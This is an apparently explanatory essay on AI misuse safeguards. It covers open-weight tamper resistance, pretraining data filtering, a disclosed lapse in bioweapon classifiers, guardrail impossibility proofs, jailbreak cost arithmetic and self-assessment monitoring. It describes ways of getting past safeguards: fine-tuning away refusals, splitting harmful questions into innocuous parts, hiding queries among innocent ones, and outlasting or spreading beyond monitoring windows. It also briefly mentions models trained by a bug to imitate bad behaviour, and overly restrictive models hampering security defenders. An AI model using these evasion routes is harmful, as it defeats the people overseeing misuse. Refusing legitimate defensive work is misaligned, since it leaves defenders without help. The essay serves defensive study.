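The argument for building safety into a model's weights is strongest when the developer publishes those weights. People who download them don't have to run the developer's filter, so preventing misuse depends on whether the safeguards in the weights survive further training.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) simulated an attacker's retraining during training and adjusted the weights so that the safeguard would survive it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined such methods and found that modest changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat them. A safeguard may fail against forms of retraining its designers didn't test, and an attacker with the weights can experiment in private for as long as they like.

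Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data leaves less for retraining to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

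The experiment with filtered training data is the best evidence that a safeguard in the weights can withstand an owner who tries to remove it, but it has two large limitations. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool, so filtering protects least when the attacker already has good documents and needs help understanding them. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the experiment cannot settle whether a much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from general biology. Filtering may also work better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers on enhancing pathogens, but finding software vulnerabilities takes the same skills as ordinary programming.

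Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove their safeguards and measured what the models could then do, rather than trying to make the safeguards permanent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the exercise. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with access to a web browser, at biological threat tasks. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It added little, if anything, to the biological capabilities already available from other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

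The study's test is right for an open release because it excludes safeguards that a downloader can delete. But its result depends on how well OpenAI's own researchers could bring out the model's abilities in 2025, and retraining methods and search tools have improved since. Like the capability-gain criterion in Anthropic's jailbreak ratings, the comparison with other open models also becomes more lenient as those models improve, so the total capability available can keep rising even if each release adds only a little.

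### Limiting capability is a different goal from alignment

Data filtering and the gpt-oss study concern what a model is able to do, whereas refusal training concerns which requests it turns down. Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) argue that limiting capability should be a goal separate from alignment.

The distinction between alignment and a lack of dangerous knowledge matters because a model can have one without the other. A well-aligned model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuse, so its safety depends on users being unable to bypass the refusal. A model that never learned the chemistry is harmless in that respect even if it would comply with the request.

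People who say that safety must lie inside the model may be asking for different things. For a hosted model, they could want better judgment about whom to help and with what, which would reduce the need for broad filters like Fable 5's. For an open-weight model, judgment offers little protection because the owner can change it, so safety depends mostly on limiting the model's capabilities. As with unlearning, those limits also deprive legitimate researchers of the knowledge.

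### Switched off by accident

Closed models normally keep their filters because the developer controls the servers, but the developer can fail to run them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

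The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record that the classifiers had been bypassed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even the less capable would-be attackers. Constantin adds that a later review by a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. This suggests little serious misuse, to the extent that the model's review can be trusted.

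The flag did not change the weights, so any refusal training in those models still applied. Model-level safeguards have the advantage of being present wherever the model runs, even where someone has forgotten to connect a filter. Such gaps may not be rare. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points to another incident in the same document, where a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. He shares Anthropic's worry that similar gaps exist, and thinks an attacker who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them without needing a jailbreak. Some gaps are intentional. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and after incidents in such environments, Anthropic asked all of them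 to commit to a set of precautions.

But mistakes can also affect a model's weights. thezvi describes a bug that briefly trained an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to imitate bad behaviour it was only supposed to report. Anthropic noticed and restarted training from an earlier point. In another case, filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data were misconfigured for several model generations, and nobody noticed. Those transcripts had nothing to do with weapons, but a filter for dangerous biology could fail in the same way. Anthropic could close the contractor gap by correcting a flag, but a model that has learned the wrong material needs retraining.

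## The case that no safeguard on a model will hold for good

Sceptics often conflate two arguments. One is that attackers will always find another jailbreak, however many a developer patches. The other is that much misuse needs no jailbreak, because the requests look just like ordinary work. A developer can respond to the first by making jailbreaks slower and harder to find, but this doesn't prevent misuse through requests that there is no apparent reason to block.

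### Proofs that perfect guardrails do not exist

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Apostol Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies a later version of that theorem to guardrails, by which he means any rules or filters that decide which prompts a model may answer. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a journal published the proof in May 2026. It runs as follows:

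1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes a longer one.
2. Pick a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore need a program longer than *n* bits to print them.
3. Suppose a checker could verify this fact about even one such prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
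4. That program would be short. It needs a fixed set of instructions plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n* it would be shorter than *n* bits, yet it would print a prompt that no program so short can print. The checker can therefore never verify the fact.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will always get past any finite set of guardrails, but the four steps don't show that. The checker cannot verify how long a program must be to print a certain prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. The proof also doesn't require a guardrail to let harmless prompts through, so the guardrail could block everything. Vassilev's informal reason for expecting more jailbreaks is more persuasive. Human language is ambiguous, so a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or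 a thief.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) do include the missing requirement in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Their perfect guard inspects a model's outputs, blocks every forbidden one and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite string of text, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines correctly whether an output breaks it. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard, and a perfect guard would itself provide such an algorithm.

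An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action is undecidable. A program can wait for another computation to finish before doing harm, and no algorithm can tell for every computation whether it will finish. Any guard enforcing an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and if it lets nothing forbidden through, it must block infinitely many harmless outputs.

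Real services limit the length of an answer, which changes the result. With a limit, there are only finitely many possible outputs, so a table listing the right verdict for each would be a perfect guard. Amer and colleagues point this out themselves, and add that no general method produces such guards from the length limit alone. Nobody could build the table for a real chatbot, but the obstacle is then computational, as in the proof by Ball and colleagues. Exact enforcement can be practical for AI agents that act on a computer. A monitor that checks every action and can stop it can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as certain commands to a device, though it would not prevent harm built up from ordinary actions.

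Neither proof shows how often a safeguard fails, which could be every hour or once a decade. Nor does either show how much work it takes to find a failure, or give attackers a method for doing so. Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in ordinary use, although a low average error rate offers little protection against attackers who search for them. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce something.

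### Misuse without a jailbreak

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make an argument that would hold even if nobody found another jailbreak. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing ones.

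They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Someone attempting bioterrorism would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, since the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it, and they put memorised copyrighted text in a similar category. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to detect whether the subject consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse to generate any nude images, because this restricts users far less than refusing to write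 any emails would.

That correction weakens the general argument. If a blanket refusal can be justified even when the model lacks context, then the lack of context doesn't settle whether a safeguard belongs in the model. That depends on how many legitimate users the refusal hurts and how much harm it prevents. Anthropic made the same kind of tradeoff when it blocked Fable 5 from almost all biology.

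Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should mainly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They acknowledge that such defenses place a large burden on the rest of society. They also think a company that hosts a model can usefully review accounts after the fact. A reviewer can look at hundreds of queries together, and sometimes at the attack itself, whereas a safeguard that judges one request at a time lacks that context. Their objection therefore applies as much to a classifier that reads a single exchange as to trained refusal.

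In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. He argued that finding the best place takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor never called alignment useless, so the disagreement is mostly about how large their exceptions are.

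How easily a harmful request can be told from a harmless one depends on the type of harm. A request for complete instructions to make a nerve agent is easy to distinguish from chemistry homework, but a phishing email looks like any other email. Cybersecurity requests fall in between, and misjudging them hurts defenders. David Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes how increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack.

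### Raising the cost of an attack

Developers who rely on layered defense can accept, as Anthropic does, that perfection is impossible, and argue that safeguards only have to make misuse too difficult to be worthwhile. The number of attempts matters as much as the failure rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

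| Chance of success per attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts will probably fail against someone who can try 200 times. If the developer notices the attempts and bans the account after 20, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%, as it would if the safeguard failed a tenth as often. But ten accounts with 20 attempts each restore the original odds, so bans work only where new accounts are hard to get. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the table assumes.

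Vassilev's remedy follows the same reasoning. In NIST's announcement of the proof, he recommends constant red teaming, continual updates, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an exploit succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured how long its experts take to break some safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took about 10 minutes on an earlier model and more than seven hours on a model released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. By the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, the Institute had also made some progress towards a universal jailbreak for that model.

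Seven hours is a serious obstacle for an angry amateur who lacks the experts' skills, but only a day's work for a well-funded group that employs such experts. The comparison also covers just two models, so it does not show how quickly safeguards in general are improving.

Automation may again reduce the effort needed to find jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. A developer can use such a system for the continual search Vassilev calls for, finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Attackers who build something similar will need less human expertise for each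 attempt, though they will still need access to the model.

### Harm spread over many requests

In January 2025, a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT, though he had not asked it how to build a bomb. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show how someone can split a harmful project into questions that look ordinary on their own.

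They built a benchmark to measure how well this works. From 4,800 generated candidates, they kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions. Weak models usually got these questions wrong, safety-trained models refused them, and several strong, compliant models agreed on the answers. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. When the researchers split the questions into harmless-looking parts and combined the answers, the score rose to 50.6%. The best conventional jailbreak they tried reached 18.7%. The rise from 1.3% overstates the real gain, because guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test. For models that refused less to begin with, splitting the questions often worked no better than conventional jailbreaks.

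Llama Guard, a classifier that read one prompt at a time, could barely recognise the parts. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. Brown and colleagues then tried a system that stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and asked a model to judge them together. This raised the score of a larger Llama model from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the retrained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79.

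Attackers could still hide harmful queries among many innocent ones, which increased false positives for every classifier tested. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the queries to one person. The users were simulated, so the scores don't measure how many honest biologists a real service would flag.

### Asking the model to report misuse

Anthropic has since begun to use Claude itself to look for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a short extra instruction after each reply to prompt Claude to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the extra step takes little compute.

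On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates were measured against the classifier's judgments, so they don't count misuse that both systems missed. On a busy service, a 1% false-positive rate would also produce far too many false flags for people to review individually.

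Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its security team, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In Anthropic's tests, using the method to block attackers instantly reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker knows at once to try something else. As a silent monitor, it has found large cases, including more than 100,000 serious violations related to child abuse by a single customer.

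O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt capable of getting past the model's alignment may also mislead its review of the conversation. A separate classifier has less context but took no part in the exchange. This is the problem of correlated failures again, and the 78% figure does not rule it out, since an average over all flagged conversations could hide much worse results on successful jailbreaks. The evidence better supports adding self-assessment as another layer than using it to replace the existing ones.

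### Monitoring without keeping the customer's data

Connecting requests made on different days requires storing them. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 for this reason, but banks, law firms and other regulated customers found it hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise, which entered public beta in November 2026. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys, while automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen login credentials.

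Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that when the system finds a suspicious pattern, it sends the customer a report that contains no prompts or answers. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations, so the customer's security team must investigate. This works well for a bank whose employee's account has been stolen, but it is much weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the culprit. A patient attacker could also spread the work over a longer period than the window covers, or across several AI companies.

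Monitoring does catch real operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. However, the report covers only operations that Anthropic noticed, so it cannot show what share escaped detection.

A developer also can't monitor models that run on an attacker's own computer. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited response to 44% of 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for the best two. An attacker blocked by a closed service can therefore often get help from an open-weight model, though a less capable one. The email scanners and other downstream defenses that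 Narayanan and Kapoor recommend still work against that attacker, because they don't depend on which model wrote the message.
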